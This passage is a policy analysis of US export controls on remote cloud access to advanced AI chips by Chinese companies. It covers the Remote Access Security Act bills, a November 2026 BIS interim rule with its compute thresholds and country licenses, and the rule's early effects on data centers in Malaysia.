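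The risk finding could cause more trouble. BIS could easily say that using an advanced AI chip "could pose" a serious risk to national security, but the Senate's "has demonstrated" is harder to satisfy. BIS might read it as requiring one finding about a whole class of chips, based on what models trained on them have already done. A company resisting a license requirement could argue that BIS needs evidence about the particular use, and that no such evidence exists for a model nobody has trained yet. The Senate text's examples of serious risks include models that make weapons of mass destruction much easier to build and surveillance designed to undermine human rights, but none describes an ordinary commercial chatbot. The words "such as" leave room for other risks, but BIS would have to argue for them.

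The Senate text also gives more weight to the costs for business. It requires a public report within a year on subjects including privacy and compliance costs, and requires BIS to tell Congress how planned rules might affect the competitiveness of American cloud companies. The House text requires information only about effects on the economy in general.

### Three customers

If a laboratory in Shanghai rented a cluster of Blackwell chips in Malaysia and installed its own software on the bare machines, BIS could require a license under either bill once the Commerce Secretary had made the risk finding. The service is IaaS, the chips are on the control list and the customer is Chinese. McCormick's office used almost the same case to explain the Senate bill.

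Now suppose the laboratory uses a managed training platform, a form of platform as a service (PaaS), on the same chips. The House text still applies, but the Senate text does not, because it adopts the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) definition of IaaS. Under NIST's definitions, an IaaS customer controls the operating system and a PaaS customer does not. A provider could therefore put a rental outside the Senate text by managing the operating system for the customer, who would still get the same trained model.

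This is the main complaint in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It recommends that the Senate text also cover PaaS and any managed service that lets a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model, while keeping the limit to listed items. The change seems clearly worth making, because a control on training would be easy to avoid if it depended on who maintains the operating system. The word "operate" may need more thought, since it could include a service that runs a ready-made model for its customers, which is close to software as a service (SaaS).

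The third customer is a person in Shanghai who types questions into an American company's model. This is SaaS, which the Senate text does not cover. The House text covers it because the user is a foreign person accessing American software and chips through a network connection. It would also cover someone in Toronto. Only the risk finding limits the House bill's scope here, and the law firm Baker McKenzie suggests that the bill may therefore not affect all SaaS and IaaS services.

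IAPS concludes that the House text would give BIS clear authority over access to American AI models. Its example is a letter in which the Commerce Secretary required Anthropic to get a license to export, reexport or transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. The letter was based on the controls on military intelligence users and uses. It was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that it needs a license for something the general rules may not cover.

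The letter applied to the "transmission or release" of the models and referred to sending or taking them out of the country. That wording fits a copy of the model's weights but not a chat session very well, because in a chat the weights stay on the company's servers and only text crosses the border. In a 2014 opinion on cloud software, BIS did not treat this kind of remote use as an export. Anthropic nevertheless shut off access to the models. IAPS infers that the company took the letter to cover remote use, but doubts that existing law goes that far. Anthropic may also have acted out of caution, since a mistake could have brought penalties.

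The brief argues that Congress could address SaaS with a statute that sets out what BIS may and may not do about model access, so that the government relies less on powers meant for other purposes. The House text gives BIS power over SaaS without those limits. One reason to treat models separately is that the technical thresholds that identify a powerful chip do not show which models are dangerous. The Biden administration's 2025 AI Diffusion Rule had a control category for the weights of some closed models, but the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and did not enforce it.

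### Whether to restrict renting at all

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, gave the supporters' main argument in the House debate: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." If the chip controls are meant to limit the models that Chinese companies can train, it should not matter who owns the chips. Wyden made the same point when he and McCormick introduced the Senate bill.

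Supporters also argue that commercial AI in China ends up with the military. The letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation, also signed by people from the Council on Foreign Relations and two other advocacy groups, cites a Georgetown University analysis of thousands of AI-related contracts with the Chinese military. In that analysis, nearly three quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies without state ownership ties. The letter also cites a Financial Times report that iFlytek, which the US has sanctioned over human rights, used banned Nvidia chips through cloud providers.

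This evidence makes it hard to separate harmless commercial customers from military suppliers. But it does not show that the suppliers' products depended on rented chips, and many military contracts may need little computing power. A military also has good reason not to run its systems on machines abroad that a foreign company can switch off. Training is the stronger concern, because a laboratory can train a model in Malaysia, download it and run it in China for anyone.

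Opponents have said less in public about renting specifically. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued that Congress should keep the defense bill free of measures that harm the chip industry. Researchers have made a fuller case against a ban on renting. Egan and Heim preferred cloud access that providers could monitor and shut off, because they thought a ban would push Chinese customers to use foreign providers or build their own capacity. Tan thinks the US government may have allowed rentals for similar reasons.

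Monitoring is valuable only if someone does it, and cloud providers generally say that they do not. The US government cannot directly see what happens in a data center in Indonesia or Norway. But BIS could license a rental on the condition that the provider monitors and reports how the customer uses the chips. Egan and Heim's argument against banning all rentals therefore gives BIS a reason to want the power that the bills would create.

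The lost revenue would probably be modest for the industry as a whole. By King's count, Chinese customers rent about 7 percent of the computing power she thinks is available to rent, and ChinaTalk's higher estimate of Chinese rentals would make that about 11 percent. As long as computing power is scarce, other customers would take much of that capacity. Individual companies could still suffer badly, as Nscale would have in 2025 without ByteDance. Nvidia earns money from rentals too, because it sells the chips to the data center, whoever rents them.

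The objection that customers would move to foreign clouds was strong against the 2024 identity checks, which applied only to American providers. It is weaker against these bills because both cover the chips regardless of the provider's nationality. A Chinese company that left Oracle for a Japanese provider with Nvidia chips would still need any license BIS required. It could legally avoid the rule only by using chips outside US jurisdiction, which in practice are mostly Chinese. However, BIS would find it harder to catch violations abroad.

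The remaining worry is that restrictions help China's chipmakers. In the short run, these companies can do little to replace rented Nvidia chips. A Tencent cloud executive has called limited computing resources the company's most severe problem in developing AI. In November 2026, Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad before Washington could act, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026). They would hardly have done this if domestic chips were an adequate substitute. The worry is more serious over several years, because customers who cannot rent American chips have more reason to pay for Chinese ones and adapt their software to them. It is hard to judge how much restrictions on renting would add, since the ban on buying the best Nvidia chips already gives customers much the same reason.

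Cloud companies would also face compliance costs for customers who have nothing to do with China. Wise, an export lawyer at Crowell & Moring, warns that the House bill could significantly disrupt the companies' compliance work, which for nearly 20 years has assumed that supplying computing power is not an export. Latham & Watkins advises companies to plan for losing access to cloud services while a license application is pending. The Senate text would limit that risk to customers from four countries, while under the House text the risk would depend on how narrowly BIS wrote its rules.

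## Licensing data centers that serve Chinese companies: the November 2026 rule

BIS acted before Congress did. On November 16, 2026, it released an interim final rule on remote access, which took effect on publication three days later. The 2018 Act allowed BIS to issue the rule without asking for comments first. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and may still change the text. The rule came at an awkward time for the Commerce Department. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, while US officials were investigating Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's customers. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department push back against its critics.

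The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), as the rule is called, makes four changes:

- It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center that provides a lot of computing power to companies with headquarters in Country Group D:5 or Macau.
- It requires a license to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.
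- It tightens the checks that chip factories and packaging companies must make on the companies that design the chips.
- It repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025.

### How the rule reaches renting

BIS wrote the rule as an end-use control, so the license requirement still applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, not to renting itself. The rule adds a new purpose that triggers the requirement. For example, a server builder that ships Nvidia chips to Norway now needs a license if it knows that the Norwegian data center will rent them to ByteDance on a large scale.

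This gives BIS a stronger legal basis than a new definition of "export" would have. The 2018 Act lets it restrict exports, reexports and transfers for end uses that threaten national security, as BIS says in a separate notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The old advisory opinions would be less useful to a company challenging the rule, because they dealt with providing computing power, not shipping chips.

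The rule also covers chips that are already in a data center, because the EAR defines a "transfer (in-country)" to include a change in how someone uses an item within the same foreign country, even if the item never moves. If a data center in Malaysia has been renting its chips to local banks and then rents them to a laboratory in Shanghai, that change of use counts as a transfer, and the owner or operator needs a license. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement applies even to an operator that had no part in the original export.

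Small rentals still require no license. Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that BIS has considerably narrowed its old position on cloud computing but has not abandoned it.

### Who needs a license

Nscale's lease to ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary at Glomfjord in Norway, with 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips, is a convenient test case.

The control covers chips classified under 3A090, computers that contain them, and the related software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory, which has its own subcategory. BIS normally exempts foreign-made products with only a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster notes that companies cannot use that exemption here. BIS also kept its claim to worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, such as Nvidia's, which are made in Taiwan. The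 control clearly covers the B200s at Glomfjord.

Whether the rule requires a license depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, regardless of where the data center is, although Johnson described the rule as restricting sales to data centers in embargoed countries. The Glomfjord lease needs a license because ByteDance has its headquarters in Beijing. The requirement also covers indirect access, such as through a reseller.

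BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers. This restores much of what the 2024 identity checks were meant to do, and also applies to foreign operators.

A supplier needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the end use when the transaction takes place. The word has the same broad meaning as in BIS's other rules. Nscale knows who its tenant is. A chipmaker may know much less, because it often sells to a server builder, which then sells to an operator that may not have found its tenants yet. In the INF Tech deal, the server builder's knowledge would have been easy to establish, since it found the customer itself.

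**The amount of computing power.** The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so roughly 300 B200s reach the threshold. That is a little over four of the 72-chip racks that INF Tech rented in Jakarta. The Glomfjord lease comes to about 91 million TPP, more than seven times the threshold.

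Whether 12 million is low enough depends on what BIS wants to prevent. DeepSeek's V3 training run would take about five months on 760 H100s. A developer also needs chips for experiments, but one willing to wait could still train a useful model below the threshold. It could not train anything close to the 2026 frontier in a reasonable time. The threshold also measures only the size of a cluster, whereas Egan and Heim would have counted the operations a customer ran, which also reflect how long it keeps the chips.

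It is not entirely clear whether the computing-power threshold applies to each customer from the listed countries or to all of them combined. Morrison Foerster describes it as covering access for "companies" from those countries, Wiley's alert refers to "an entity", and BIS uses both wordings in its introduction. If all such customers' computing power is combined, a data center with several mid-sized Chinese tenants could need a license even though none of them would require one alone.

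**Linked data centers.** An operator must add up computing power across sites that form a single network, sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data "as a unified whole". Without this provision, a provider could divide one large rental among several buildings. But big cloud companies connect most of their sites in some such way, so they may have to count Chinese customers across much of their business. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider keeping the computing that serves these customers separate, and expects the method for adding up computing power to be a main subject of the comments.

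The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user. BIS argues that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is large because recommendations are central to ByteDance's social media business and Alibaba's online shops. Both companies also develop large AI models, which can use the same chips, so a provider that relies on the exemption has to know what its tenant is running. Nscale may be better placed than most to do this because its loan terms already required such monitoring.

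Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold before publication have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. If they don't, BIS writes, they will "face future export restrictions". The wording is unusual, since companies that export without a required license normally risk penalties for the export itself. BIS probably chose it because an unchanged rental involves no new export or transfer to penalize. It can instead threaten the operator's supply of new chips. That threat is serious for a growing cloud company, which has to keep buying from Nvidia, but much weaker for an operator that has all the chips it needs.

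The operator must have the license within the 90 days, so a slow answer from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could do as much damage as a refusal. BIS will review applications case by case, with no general presumption that it will refuse them. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for sales of certain chips to China itself. Chinese companies may therefore be allowed to buy some chips and also to rent some. How much the new rule restricts them will depend on decisions BIS has yet to make.

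### The five countries and the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule

The license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who will rent the chips. BIS chose these countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, and the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Companies headquartered in the United States can receive chips in the five countries without this license. In return, they must file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

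The exemption for American companies applies only to the country requirement. Oracle could bring chips into Johor for most customers without a license, but it would still need one to supply ByteDance above the threshold. The two requirements combine as follows:

| Data center | Customers | License for new advanced chips? |
|---|---|---|
| American company in Malaysia | American companies | No, but someone must file reports |
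| American company in Malaysia | ByteDance, above the threshold | Yes, because of the customer |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Malaysian companies | Yes, because of the country |
| British company in Norway | European companies | No |
| British company in Norway | ByteDance, above the threshold | Yes, because of the customer |

The change for chip factories addresses another way around the controls, where a company designs its own AI chip and has it made abroad. Factories must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless the designer has approval or the factory can show otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways to show otherwise when the designer or its parent company is in a country that AI chips can't be exported to without a license.

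The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled chips very differently, through a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers and capped how much computing power some of them could import. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of Biden's Commerce Department, published it in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. After industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in the regulations for another 18 months.

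This caused confusion about older controls that the Diffusion Rule had rewritten. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the announcement had opened a way to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' operations outside China. BIS issued guidance one weekend to close it. According to the trade law article *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), BIS held in June 2026 that the license requirement for companies headquartered in China predated the Diffusion Rule and had applied all along. The guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had.

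The November repeal removes the worldwide license requirement, several license exceptions and the category for model weights. It settles the confusion but makes the new control depend more on information about customers. A cap on a country's imports would have limited the total available there, regardless of who rented it. Outside the five countries and the places that older controls cover, the government now relies on someone recognizing that the customer is Chinese and that the rental is large.

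### What the rule leaves in dispute

BIS describes the new control as a "logical extension" of existing ones, and in the rule it makes claims about the legal status of data centers that served Chinese companies before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". An operator could cite BIS's own advisory opinions in response, and seems to have the better argument, at least where it bought its chips lawfully and did not know of any forbidden military use. The question still matters for deals that have ended, because BIS can bring a case years after an export.

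The rule's authorship is strange too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes its own regulations, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes this one as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House's security staff. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. This does not make the rule invalid, since BIS issued it under its own authority. But BIS officials will have to decide what its terms mean, and the press release reads as though they wanted some distance from the rule.

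The rule probably does not cover chips in the United States. BIS refers to data centers "wherever located" in one passage and to "overseas" or "foreign" data centers in others, but the license requirement applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. Nvidia's sale of chips to Oracle for a data center in Texas involves none of these, so "wherever located" most likely means anywhere abroad. If so, ByteDance can keep renting chips in Texas that it could rent in Norway only from a licensed provider. Both versions of the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate the Texas rentals too.

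The largest practical doubt is whether BIS can enforce the rule. The agency has to rely on companies to identify a customer's real owners, the purpose of a rental and its true size, and a mistake or false statement about any of these could let a rental through. Checking these details abroad usually requires the local government's help.

Megaspeed's case shows how long that can take. Investigators opened the case in 2024, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company at about the same time. BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 17 months later. Building a case about smuggled chips may be harder than checking a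 lease, but the rule gives existing data centers and the officials who review their applications just 90 days.

### First effects in South-East Asia

BIS announced the listing of Megaspeed and six other companies on November 23 (November 24 in Asia), hours after Nvidia's board brought Huang back as chief executive. Most of the six belong to Megaspeed's group, but one, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) notes that Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

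The listing is much stricter than the new rule on rentals. Suppliers need a license to send the seven companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. But a listing does not automatically extend to a company's other subsidiaries. A rule BIS issued in September 2025 would have covered many affiliates, but it is now suspended until January 10, 2027. That may be why BIS named so many related companies separately.

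Malaysia went further than the listing required. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026), in the Business Times, reports that the country's investment authority is telling data centers not to host the seven companies, lease space to them or provide them with services. This could affect chips that are already installed, whereas an Entity listing alone does not stop the use of those chips. One of the listed companies, Speedmatrix, reportedly ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor. The Malaysian government also corrected the American list, which had placed PT Megaspeed International, an Indonesian subsidiary, in Malaysia.

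Malaysia had already said on November 18 that its data centers must comply with the US chip rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). It has good reasons to cooperate, since BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls, and Malaysia has a lot of investment to protect. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reported that data centers and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was the largest foreign investor, well ahead of China.

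Projects that depend on Chinese tenants are likely to suffer first. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had not left but had become more selective, and that such projects could have trouble raising money. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project said that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-East Asia "may not happen". That is one anonymous person's guess, and some of this capacity may never have been firm, since the same person said that operators sign up for more electricity than they need in order to lock in the price, and reserve half of it for Chinese customers.

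Operators now have a strong reason to look for Western tenants, especially American ones, because an American company can bring its own chips into Malaysia without the new country license. The Business Times has reported that the rules are shifting the country's data centers toward large American companies. Many projects still have time to change their plans, since only 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data centers were operating in November. Data centers already running chips for large Chinese customers have until February to get a license, unless the work falls under the exemption for recommendation systems.
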